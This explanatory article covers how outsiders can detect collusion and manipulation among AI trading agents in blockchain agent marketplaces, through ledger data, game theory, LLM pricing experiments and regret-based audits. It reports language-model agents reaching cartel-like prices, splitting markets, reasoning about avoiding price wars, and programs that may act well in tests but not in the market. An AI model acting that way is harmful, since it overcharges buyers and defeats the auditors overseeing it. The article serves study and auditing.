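# Detecting collusion and market manipulation among AI agents in decentralised marketplaces

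## Markets where AI agents trade without a central operator

A decentralised marketplace for AI agents is a market where anyone may register and no company admits or expels the traders. An agent here is software, usually built on a language model or a learning algorithm, that buys and sells on behalf of a person or firm. That person or firm is the agent's operator, who controls it, keeps its profits and can run many agents at once. The goods are mostly digital and cheap, such as a data lookup, a translation or a few seconds of computing time. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect this kind of trade to emerge without anyone having planned it and to be closely tied to the human economy.

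Buyers in any market depend on competition between sellers, which collusion removes, and on genuine prices, ratings and sales figures, which manipulation distorts. The company that owns an ordinary shopping site can look for both collusion and manipulation. In a decentralised marketplace, an outsider has to infer them from whatever records the traders leave, so it helps to know which records a single purchase produces.

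### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an importer's agent needs a customs form translated from Korean, may spend up to ten cents, and has no regular supplier.

A trade in these markets starts with a list of sellers. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for such lists on Ethereum and related blockchains, which are public ledgers kept in identical copies on many computers. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the internet addresses where it takes orders. An importer's agent, for example, can search these files for translators. The token is transferable, so an agent's operator can sell an old identity along with its good reputation.

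Next the agent looks up what earlier clients reported. The Reputation Registry stores each rating as a number with up to two labels and an optional link to a longer review. It holds no official score. Anyone who wants an average must choose which reviewers to include, so two buyers can reach different scores for the same seller. The contract lets any account rate an agent except that agent's owner and authorised managers. An earlier draft of the Ethereum standard required the seller to sign a permission before a client could rate it. The deployed version requires neither this permission nor a purchase.

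For expensive work, the design includes a third list, the Validation Registry. A seller could ask an independent checker to repeat the task, or to confirm through special hardware which program ran, and the checker would record a verdict. The registry does not yet exist in practice. Singh reports that its developers withdrew it for rework, and Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no working deployment on the three blockchains they studied in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

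After picking a translator, the importer's agent contacts it using Agent2Agent (A2A), a messaging protocol that Google started. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills, and the two then exchange structured messages to agree on the task and follow its progress. A2A does not assess whether either agent is trustworthy.

Payment runs over x402, a protocol named after the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The buyer requests a service, such as a translation, and the seller's server replies with code 402 and its terms, including a price of, say, eight cents. The buyer's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the signed authorisation to the blockchain and pays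 the network fee. Once the payment goes through, the seller returns the translation.

Afterwards, the importer's agent can post a rating and attach the payment record as proof of the sale, though reviewers rarely include this proof. No one has to complete every step. Many sellers take x402 payments without appearing in any ERC-8004 registry, and many registered agents have never sold anything.

### How much trade there is

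Far more agents are registered than are working. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that named at least one service, or roughly 12,000 agents (7%) in total. Even a listed service may not respond. OB-David's forum study of Ethereum alone, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of some 34,000 agents had no recorded client by 9 June 2026. About 40% of the agents belonged to owners who held more than 250 each.

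Later totals are higher but hard to reconcile. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives more than 550,000 by October, when the tracking site ASPERN showed 941,317. Counts for a single blockchain also conflict. Jin and colleagues found 40,591 identities on Base, fewer than the 50,985 that Xiong and colleagues found there in May, although registrations are permanent. The sources presumably count differently, and none of these totals is a good guide to the number of traders.

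Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. In 21.2% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. Payments within a cluster are not evidence of independent buyers, but they need not be fraudulent, since a company that keeps wallets for its customers would produce the same pattern. By value, at most $20.3 million was not provably manufactured, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. Of 910 web hosts that advertised paid services on Base, 474 answered a test request with a demand for payment.

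Other counts point to a similarly small market. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million payments on Base over 30 days in the summer of 2026, worth $639,049 in total, or about five cents each. They went from 16,892 buying addresses to 84,314 selling addresses. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's total across several blockchains at about $15.0 million from its launch in May 2025 to 21 April 2026, excluding payments that Visa's analysts identified as tests or fakes. Large companies are nevertheless preparing for growth. In July, the Linux Foundation (2026) opened a body to look after x402, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, Google, Amazon Web Services and Stripe.

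### What a platform company would normally do

An online retailer that hosts outside sellers usually asks them for a company registration or bank details before letting them sell. It sees every price, message, sale and complaint. When a seller cheats, the retailer can refund the buyer and close the seller's account.

Proof of identity is the largest gap. A registry can show that the same cryptographic key controls an account today as yesterday, but not who holds the key or how many other keys they hold. One operator can therefore control many accounts that pose as independent traders, known as Sybil identities. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* describes a partial remedy, which ties each agent to a web domain that its operator owns. A buyer could then confirm that an agent belongs to a firm it knows. But domains are cheap, so an operator can still buy several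 unrelated names and use them to pose as separate traders.

ERC-8004 also has no list of approved agents and no way to remove an agent, as QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* explains. Buyers can avoid a bad seller and search sites can hide it, but it stays registered. Visa notes that there is also no settled way to reverse a payment that goes wrong when agents are paying each other at speed.

Payments and ratings on a public blockchain are open to everyone, so outside researchers can run checks that only the company's staff could run on a private platform. But the two agents in a trade exchange the work itself and most of their messages privately, and payment records don't show who controls the wallets.

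These markets have no central operator, but they do have intermediaries in the facilitators that relay payments. Ling and colleagues found that a single facilitator dominated x402 payments on each of the two blockchains they examined. Such a firm is the closest thing these markets have to a gatekeeper, because it could refuse to relay a suspect's payments. This power is weaker than a platform's right to close an account, since the suspect could switch to another facilitator, and there were 30 on Base alone.

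### Competitive price, monopoly price and auctions

To say that prices are too high, an investigator needs to know what they would be under competition. Take two translation agents with different operators. Each translation costs its seller 2 cents, and some customers prefer one seller while others prefer the other. In thousands of translations a day, each seller's sales are

14 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price),

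with prices in cents. A seller that raises its price loses customers, and some of them go to the rival.

If both sellers charge 6 cents, each sells 14 − 12 + 6 = 8 thousand translations a day and earns 4 cents on each, or $320 a day. A seller that moves to 7 cents while its rival stays at 6 sells 6,000 translations at a margin of 5 cents and earns $300. If it moves to 5 cents instead, it sells 10,000 at a margin of 3 cents and also earns $300. Six cents is therefore the competitive price, also called the Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone.

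If both sellers charge 8 cents, each sells 14 − 16 + 8 = 6 thousand translations at a margin of 6 cents and earns $360. They would earn less at any other common price, so 8 cents is the monopoly price, the one a single owner of both sellers would choose. Customers pay a third more per translation than they would at 6 cents, and they buy a quarter fewer translations.

The higher price is unstable if the sellers are separate, because either can gain by undercutting the other. If one cuts its price to 6.5 cents and the other stays at 8, the first sells 9,000 translations and earns $405, while the other's profit drops to $270. A steady price of 8 cents between rivals therefore needs an explanation. The sellers may have an agreement or have learned to punish price cuts, or the same operator may run both and have no reason to make them compete. An investigator would also have to be sure of the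 demand formula and the costs, neither of which is given in a real market.

Many agents will bid for items rather than buy them at a listed price. In a first-price auction, every bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. When sellers compete for a buyer's order, the lowest offer wins. A buyer that bids an item's full value gains nothing by winning, so bidders bid less, and how much less depends on the competition they expect. In the textbook case, each bidder's private value for the item is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10 cents. With two bidders, the best strategy is to bid half of one's value, and with ten it is to bid nine-tenths. The seller can expect about 3.3 cents in the first case and 8.2 cents in the second. But if all ten bidders belong to one operator, that operator can win with a single bid close to zero.

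### Collusion, manipulation and concentration

Collusion, manipulation and concentration are different problems, although they often occur together. In collusion, separate operators act together when they should be competing, as when the two translators hold their price at 8 cents. Manipulation means giving other traders false signals, such as a rating for a sale that never happened or an order that the bidder plans to cancel. Concentration means that a few operators hold most of the sales, money or computing power. It can arise without deceit or agreement, for example when an operator grows large because its translations are good.

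The line between cooperation and collusion is not always obvious, even when all the facts are known. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way on some preferences in return for compensation from the other, and they present this as a useful way to settle competing preferences. But if the compensation is for not bidding, the owner of the accommodation will see one bidder paying another not to compete.

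Hidden ownership makes it even harder to tell collusion, manipulation and market concentration apart. In a market with twelve translation accounts, one operator might secretly run ten, each with 8% of sales, while two independent sellers have 10% each. If the operator sets all ten accounts' prices to 8 cents and moves them together, anyone who takes the accounts for separate firms will see a ten-member cartel, even though no separate firms have agreed on anything. If the accounts also buy from one another and leave glowing ratings, the operator is manipulating the market, because real buyers see false demand and praise. The operator holds 80% of the market, but no account exceeds 10%, so an analyst who computes a standard measure of concentration account by account, such as the Herfindahl index (the sum of squared market shares), will wrongly conclude that the market consists of many small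 competitors.

The right response depends on which description is true. Breaking up an agreement achieves nothing when there is only one party to it, and deleting the false ratings would leave the operator with its 80%. The first step is therefore to establish who controls the accounts, but the records can make separate owners look like one, or one owner look like many. Ling and colleagues point out that a company that keeps wallets for ten unrelated customers and funds them from one treasury leaves the same funding trail as one operator with ten accounts. Registrations are ambiguous in the same way. Xiong and colleagues traced 6,975 identities on Base to one account associated with a platform called Nookplot. That account passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses, so what looks like an enormous Sybil operation may not be one, though the transfers don't establish how many people control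 those addresses.

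## What counts as collusion between agents

Two translation agents with different owners might both charge 8 cents instead of the competitive 6 for several reasons. The owners may have made a deal, each agent may be keeping its price up because of how it expects the other to respond to a cut, or both may run on software that models the market incorrectly. Customers lose the same amount in each case, but bringing the price down requires a different remedy for each cause.

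### Agreements, tacit collusion and shared suppliers

Explicit collusion is an agreement between competitors to restrict competition, for example by fixing a price or dividing up the customers. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) uses the standard example of two merchants who meet in a tavern and plan to raise their prices together. US law has banned such deals for more than a century. Agents that can exchange messages could make the same deal in writing.

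Sellers can collude tacitly, without meeting to agree on prices. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own.

Sellers can also end up with the same high price because they take advice from the same supplier. Suppose both translators subscribe to one pricing service, which recommends 8 cents to each. They need not contact or even watch each other. The service may pool its clients' confidential data, or its model may tend to recommend high prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) discusses work by Cao and Hu (2026), which shows that a shared AI model can raise prices above the competitive level. This is a real possibility for trading agents, many of which run on the same few language models.

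Prices can also move together for innocent reasons. If higher network fees raise each translator's cost from 2 cents to 3, the competitive price rises from 6 cents to about 6.7. Both sellers will charge the new price without any agreement or threat, and an observer who has only the prices will see two rivals raise them together. This kind of parallel pricing is lawful. Much tacit collusion may be lawful as well, since antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) makes this point.

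Collusion differs from useful cooperation in its effect on outsiders. In *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi describes collusion as coordination between competitors that benefits them and harms third parties. Two translation agents that split a long contract to meet a deadline are coordinating, but the buyer gets the work sooner. If they instead split the buyers between them and each quotes only to its own half, every buyer loses a competing quote.

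Researchers disagree about whether tacit collusion has to involve a threat. Abada and colleagues (2024) count any outcome above the competitive level as tacit collusion if learning algorithms produce it without human design, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) adopt that definition in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives sellers a reason to keep their prices up. A high price is enough to establish collusion under the broad definition, but under Harrington's an investigator must also find out what would happen to a seller that cut its price.

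### Why a high price needs a threat behind it

The argument for the narrower definition starts from the incentive to undercut. A translator can raise its daily profit from $360 to $405 by cutting its price to 6.5 cents while its rival stays at 8 cents.

A seller that wants profit and knows about this gain will forgo it only if cheating would lose it more money later. No court will enforce the high price, so rivals must impose that loss. They must notice the cut and respond, usually by cutting their own prices, severely enough to wipe out the gain. If they would not respond, a separate seller that stays at 8 cents is making a mistake, and its customers overpay even though no cartel is holding the price up.

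The most questionable assumption is that sellers know what they could gain. A pricing program may keep charging 8 cents because it has never tried 6.5 cents.

### Patience, delay and the public ledger

Whether a threat is severe enough depends on how much the sellers value future profit. Economists measure this with the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar due in the next round of pricing. At δ = 0.9, next round's dollar is worth 90 cents now. Interest barely lowers δ for agents that change their prices every few minutes, but uncertainty can lower it a lot. If there is a 10% chance each round that the market will close for good, δ is about 0.9 even without interest.

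Suppose n sellers offer an identical service and share a monopoly profit of $1 a round. A seller that keeps to the high price earns 1/n dollars every round, and this stream is worth

(1/n) ÷ (1 − δ).

A cheat that charges slightly less attracts every customer and takes the whole dollar. This lasts for k rounds, until the rivals notice. They then start a permanent price war that leaves everyone with no profit. The cheat's total is

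1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1) = (1 − δ^k) ÷ (1 − δ).

Keeping to the high price is at least as good as cheating when 1/n ≥ 1 − δ^k, which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With four sellers, the right-hand side is 0.75. If the rivals notice cheating after one round, the cartel can hold as long as δ is at least 0.75. If they take three rounds, δ must be at least the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91. So when δ is 0.9, four sellers can sustain the monopoly price if they notice cheating within two rounds, but not if they take three.

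More sellers make a cartel harder to sustain, because each has a smaller share to lose. Ten sellers need a δ of 0.9 even if they notice a price cut after one round. But n is the number of independent sellers, so if twelve accounts belong to three operators, the threshold is 0.67 rather than 0.92. Hidden common ownership therefore makes collusion easier to sustain and harder to spot.

The formula assumes that a seller that cheats captures the entire market and that the price war never ends. Cheating earns less when customers have favourites, as the translators' customers do, but the price war that follows also reduces profits less. For the two translators, whose profit would fall to the competitive level of $320, the condition becomes δ^k ≥ (405 − 360) ÷ (405 − 320), or about 0.53. Meeting the condition shows only that a cartel could last, because sellers that always charge the competitive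 price are also in equilibrium, however patient they are.

A public ledger shortens the delay k. When invoices are private, a seller may have to infer a rival's discount from its own falling sales, but on a blockchain it can see payments of 6.5 cents arrive in the rival's account. In the four-seller market with δ at 0.9, cutting the delay from three rounds to one makes an unworkable cartel workable. An auditor can see the same payments, but the sellers know more about costs and what a normal job is worth. Neither can be certain from the ledger alone that a small payment reflects a discount, because the ledger records the amount and not the work, and the payment may be for a short document.

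### Price indexes and profit indexes

Most studies summarise a market with a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. The price version is

(actual price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price),

and the profit version replaces each price with the corresponding profit. If both translators charge 7 cents, the price index is (7 − 6) ÷ (8 − 6) = 0.5. Each sells 7,000 translations a day at a margin of 5 cents and earns $350, so the profit index is (350 − 320) ÷ (360 − 320) = 0.75.

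The profit index and the price index can also give opposite results. If both sellers charge 10 cents, each sells only 4,000 translations and earns $320, the same as the competitive profit. The profit index is then 0, but the price index is 2, which means customers are paying more than a monopolist would charge. Neither index measures collusion in Harrington's sense. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, make this point about their own index, which shows where an outcome lies but not whether anyone is enforcing it.

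### Experiments with identical agents

The best-known early evidence comes from Calvano and colleagues, who used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices in recent rounds. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it used towards a target, which is the profit just earned plus the best estimate for the next round multiplied by a discount factor, δ. If the old estimate was $3,000, the profit $360, δ 0.9 and the best next estimate $3,200, the target is $360 + 0.9 × $3,200 = $3,240. A program that moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target records $3,024. Because the estimates include profit from later rounds, they can come to reflect a rival's retaliation.

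Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of market conditions, mostly with two sellers. The sellers were programs that could not communicate and began with no knowledge of the market. They tended to settle on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. They also learned to punish a seller that cut its price by keeping prices low for a limited period, then gradually returning to the earlier level. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial. When Tran and Yu reran the two-seller game, they measured a price index of 0.73 and a profit index of 0.86.

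The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which would be expensive in a real market. Language models remove this obstacle because they can set sensible prices almost at once. Fish and colleagues put two agents running GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent received every past price and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or describe how demand worked.

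One experiment compared two sets of instructions for AI pricing agents, with 21 runs of each. One set repeated that profit was the goal, and the other added a reminder that a price below the competitor's usually brings more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both. The instructions that repeated the profit goal led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. An operator could therefore end up with cartel-like prices from an instruction that seems harmless.

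Fish and colleagues also looked for a motive. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers returned to early rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices than it had without the change. This is good evidence that concern about price wars can keep prices up, though it doesn't establish that the rival would have started one.

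These results may depend on the model. Fish and colleagues report that their findings held with GPT-5.2. But when Tran and Yu used the same protocol with that model, only two of eight sessions had a cartel-like outcome.

Agents can also avoid competing by selling different things. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) describes two firms that chose how much to supply of each of two goods. Each good's price was 100 minus half the number of units of it on sale. One firm could make the first good for 40 and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. Competing firms would each supply both goods, for a total of about 73 units of each at a price of 63. A monopolist with the lower cost would sell 60 units of each good at 70.

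In a representative run of 50 rounds with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only supplier of one good. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73% of its competitive level. Under full monopoly pricing, it would have been about 67%. Many of the six models tested divided the goods this way, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

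Once a firm had left a market, it never returned. By the paper's demand formula, a firm earning a monopoly profit of 1,800 a round could have earned about 200 more by supplying 20 units of its rival's good. Lin and colleagues take this restraint as a sign that the agents foresaw retaliation. They may have, but the runs contain no retaliation because neither firm returned. The firms' behaviour would have looked the same if each had just dropped its less profitable product.

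### Markets with different models

In all these main experiments, the sellers were copies of each other. Agents in an open marketplace, however, will have different models, instructions and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) find that some kinds of variety help prevent collusion. They assume that sellers return permanently to the competitive price after any price cut, and predict that a cartel will be harder to sustain if one member is impatient or cannot see the others' prices.

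In tests with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, two agents instructed to maximise profit over a long horizon raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when one agent had a short horizon, and 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. The effect of access to past prices matters for public ledgers, because a ledger gives every seller the same view of past payments.

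A difference in model size had almost no effect. When a model with 32 billion parameters was paired with one with 14 billion, prices still rose by 21%, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Replacing one language model with a Q-learning program had a much larger effect, limiting the rise to between 2% and 8%, depending on whether the program kept learning. However, Fish and colleagues found that their results held when sellers used different pricing agents, so this effect may depend on which agents are paired.

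Adding sellers produced a less regular pattern. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the competitive price falls as sellers are added, widening the gap between it and the monopoly price. In a similar market described in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% with four.

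Lee ran the broadest test of mixed models, using the cheapest current model from each of four companies with its reasoning turned down as far as possible. The test covered 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs per combination, and in each run four sellers competed for 200 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds for eight of the combinations. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those rounds.

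| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Price index | Profit index | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 14 |
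| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 5 |

Overall, mixing models made no significant difference to the profit index, which averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones. Which models were mixed seemed to matter more. Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than any other model's average, and prices tended to stop changing after about 30 rounds. Gemini's presence raised the final price in markets with Claude or DeepSeek. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less profitable for sellers than the uniform average, and half of its runs ended near the competitive outcome. The effects of individual pairings are less certain because none remained significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

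The GPT-only market is a real case of the 10-cent example. Sellers earned less than under competition, while customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged. Prices drifted throughout, and the agents' notes contained a rule to stay near rivals' prices but no profit calculation. An auditor who checked only profits would have cleared this market, even though its prices were the highest of any market.

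An auditor also cannot assume that the seller with the highest profit led the prices up. When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers were mixed, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. The profit index was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.87 for DeepSeek, so the followers earned more by pricing just below the leaders.

### Petrol stations and rents

Experiments give researchers control over costs and demand, but real sellers have more at stake. Keppo and colleagues note that firms haven't used language models to set prices for long enough to produce much public data, so the field evidence mostly concerns older pricing software.

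The clearest case comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024), whose findings Lee summarises, found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had merely forecast demand better, a lone adopter should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the higher margins came from how the two programs interacted. It is unclear from this pattern whether the stations punished price cuts or took similar advice from the same supplier.

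In the US rental market, the main concern is that landlords share a software supplier. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the Justice Department's case against the firm targeted the sharing of information between them, according to Keppo and colleagues. Their result on unequal data offers some support for the theory behind the case. But the case doesn't measure how much rents rose, and an experiment with two simulated sellers can't either.

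Wider surveys of firms are harder to interpret. Adams and colleagues (2026), cited by Fish and colleagues, found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. The software could have caused the faster growth, but firms whose markups were already growing may also have been more likely to adopt it.

### High prices without a cartel

Some researchers doubt that algorithms with cartel-like prices are colluding. Calvano and colleagues discuss an early study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce and restricted output as a cartel would. The programs restricted it even more when they had no memory of past actions and counted only the current round's profit, conditions that make punishment impossible. Their behaviour looks more like a failure to learn the best strategy than collusion.

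In the translator example, such a failure can lead to exactly the monopoly price. Suppose each translator ignores its rival and estimates demand from its own sales alone, and both happen to raise their price from 6 cents to 8 at the same time. Each sees its sales fall from 8,000 to 6,000, a loss of 1,000 sales for each cent of the increase. If it had raised its price alone, it would have lost 2,000 for each cent. Each therefore underestimates how much its customers care about price, and concludes that it will sell 14,000 translations minus 1,000 for every cent it charges. The most profitable price under that mistaken formula is 8 cents. Both sellers stay there, although either could cut its price to 6.5 cents without provoking retaliation.

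Wu and Zeevi studied sellers that ignore their rivals. In three simulated runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the monopoly price and one in between. But if sellers kept experimenting with their prices at a steady rate, the market returned to the competitive outcome, and a seller that took its rivals' prices into account earned more than one that did not. Calvano and colleagues make the related argument that firms would soon drop an algorithm that fell far short of maximising profit. This is persuasive for a large retailer with a pricing department, but less so for someone who runs a cheap agent on its default settings and never learns what a different price would have earned.

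Language models can make mistakes of this kind too. In four of Lee's 20 Gemini-only runs, all the sellers kept their price at 3.00, where they happened to start, and earned less than half the competitive profit. Their notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. It is also far from clear that cheating would have been unprofitable in the more profitable Gemini and Claude markets. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. However, Lee counted only the immediate response, and some of the undercuts may have been as small as a cent.

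Sales records alone will rarely show whether agents are colluding. In a cartel that works, nobody cheats, so the records may contain no punishment. When prices do fall together, the cause may be ordinary competition. A translation agent that maximises only today's profit will cut its price by a quarter of a cent for every cent its rival cuts. An investigator could settle the question by forcing one seller to lower its price, ideally in a copy of the market, and measuring whether the others cut theirs by more than this competitive response, and by enough to make the forced cut unprofitable.

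## Auditing one seller's record of prices and sales

An investigator needs control of a seller, or a working copy of the market, to force that seller to cut its price. An auditor with neither can still examine the records that a pricing program keeps as it trades. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) proposed a test that uses one seller's records, known as its transcript, without the program's code or rival sellers' records. They argue that a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour. Trial runs are also unreliable, because a program can behave well on test inputs and differently in the market, just as Volkswagen's cars emitted less in emissions tests than on the road.

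### Two measures of regret

The auditor calculates the seller's regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned at other prices if its rivals' prices and its buyers had stayed the same. Let p_t be the price the seller posted in round t, u_t(p) the profit that price p would have earned in that round, and T the number of rounds.

Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's record with the best single price. It is the largest value, over all prices q, of

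(1/T) × Σ [u_t(q) − u_t(p_t)].

Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. A replacement rule σ might, for example, turn every 10 into an 8 and leave every 8 alone. Calibrated regret is the largest value, over all such rules, of

(1/T) × Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

Suppose an agent sells data lookups that cost it almost nothing, at either 8 or 10 cents, and meets one buyer per round. In half the rounds, buyers have a cheap alternative, so 70% would pay 8 cents but only 40% would pay 10. In the other half, 70% would pay either price. The agent gets its prices backwards, charging 10 cents when buyers have the alternative and 8 cents when they don't.

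| Rounds | Price posted | Average profit at 8 cents | Average profit at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers have an alternative | 10 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Buyers have no alternative | 8 | 5.6 | 7 |

The agent earns 4.8 cents a round on average. It would have earned 5.6 by always charging 8 and 5.5 by always charging 10, so its best-in-hindsight regret is 0.8. Replacing every 10 with an 8 would gain 1.6 cents a round in the half of rounds where it charged 10, and replacing every 8 with a 10 would gain 1.4 cents a round in the other half. Its calibrated regret is therefore (1.6 + 1.4) ÷ 2 = 1.5.

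The two measures give the same result when a seller never changes its price. If both translators from the earlier example charge 8 cents, each earns $360 a day but could have earned $405 at 6.5 cents, so each has a regret of $45. At the competitive price of 6 cents, their regret is zero.

### Why low regret counts as competitive conduct

The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so it leaves out retaliation. A translator in a cartel may stay at 8 cents to avoid a price war, but the $45 it gives up each day still counts as regret. A seller that already earns as much as it can given its rivals' prices has no regret.

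Hartline and colleagues treat this second kind of seller as competitive. They want a standard that any seller can meet whatever its rivals do, and that lets sellers use what they know about demand. Hotels in a business district, for instance, may all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. Low calibrated regret allows this, and existing learning algorithms can achieve it against any rivals. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, the market approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by switching to a different price every time it would charge a particular one.

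The audit can show that a seller has failed to compete, but not why. Two translators that reach 8 cents through a mistaken demand formula have the same $45 regret as two cartel members or two accounts of one operator. The auditor can therefore detect the high price without knowing who owns the accounts, but needs other evidence to choose a remedy.

A failed audit also doesn't identify who gains from high prices. If one translator stays at 8 cents and the other charges its best reply of 6.5, the first has a regret of about $70 a day and the second has none, although the second earns more. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) points out that a seller that deliberately leads prices up can look the same as one that posts a high price out of ignorance.

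### What the weaker measure misses

Best-in-hindsight regret is easier to keep low, but a test based on it misses some collusion. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers, whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers who value each product between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could have earned with the best single price, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

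Best-in-hindsight regret can vanish for both sellers at high prices even when neither has private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which one such seller manoeuvres the other into high prices that benefit both. The manoeuvred seller uses a common type of algorithm that favours the price with the best average result over its whole history, so old results keep it at a price after conditions have changed. An algorithm that minimises calibrated regret avoids this because it tracks regret separately for the rounds in which it used each price.

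Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, strengthened the case for the stricter measure. They studied two sellers under logit demand, a standard formula in which the cheaper seller's share of customers grows gradually as the price gap widens. If customers must buy from one of the two, sellers with vanishing best-in-hindsight regret can reach arbitrarily high prices. Sellers with vanishing calibrated regret end up within two price steps of the competitive price in almost every round.

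Their proof works by elimination, which the translators' market can illustrate. If neither translator ever charges more than 12 cents, the best reply is never above 7.5, so 7.5 earns more than any higher price in every round. Once both sellers have learned to avoid those higher prices, the best reply is at most about 6.4 cents, then 6.1, and so on down to 6. The result covers any agent that learns to avoid prices that another price has almost always beaten. It doesn't cover the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues, which will accept a loss today for higher profits later. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the result's main limitation. The result probably doesn't cover language models that plan around price wars either.

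### Estimating sales at other prices

A transcript shows what the seller sold at the price it posted, but regret also depends on what it would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues' method relies on sellers that choose their prices partly at random and record the probabilities. Each time the seller posts a price, the auditor divides the resulting sales by the probability of posting that price and enters zero for every other price.

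Suppose the lookup agent posts a price of 10 cents with probability 0.1. If it posts that price and the buyer accepts, the auditor enters 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 sales at 10 cents. Otherwise the auditor enters zero. If 40% of buyers would accept, the auditor enters 10 in 4% of rounds, so the average entry is 0.4, which matches the acceptance rate. The estimate is right on average even if demand changes every round, but it is very noisy because it consists of a few large numbers among many zeros.

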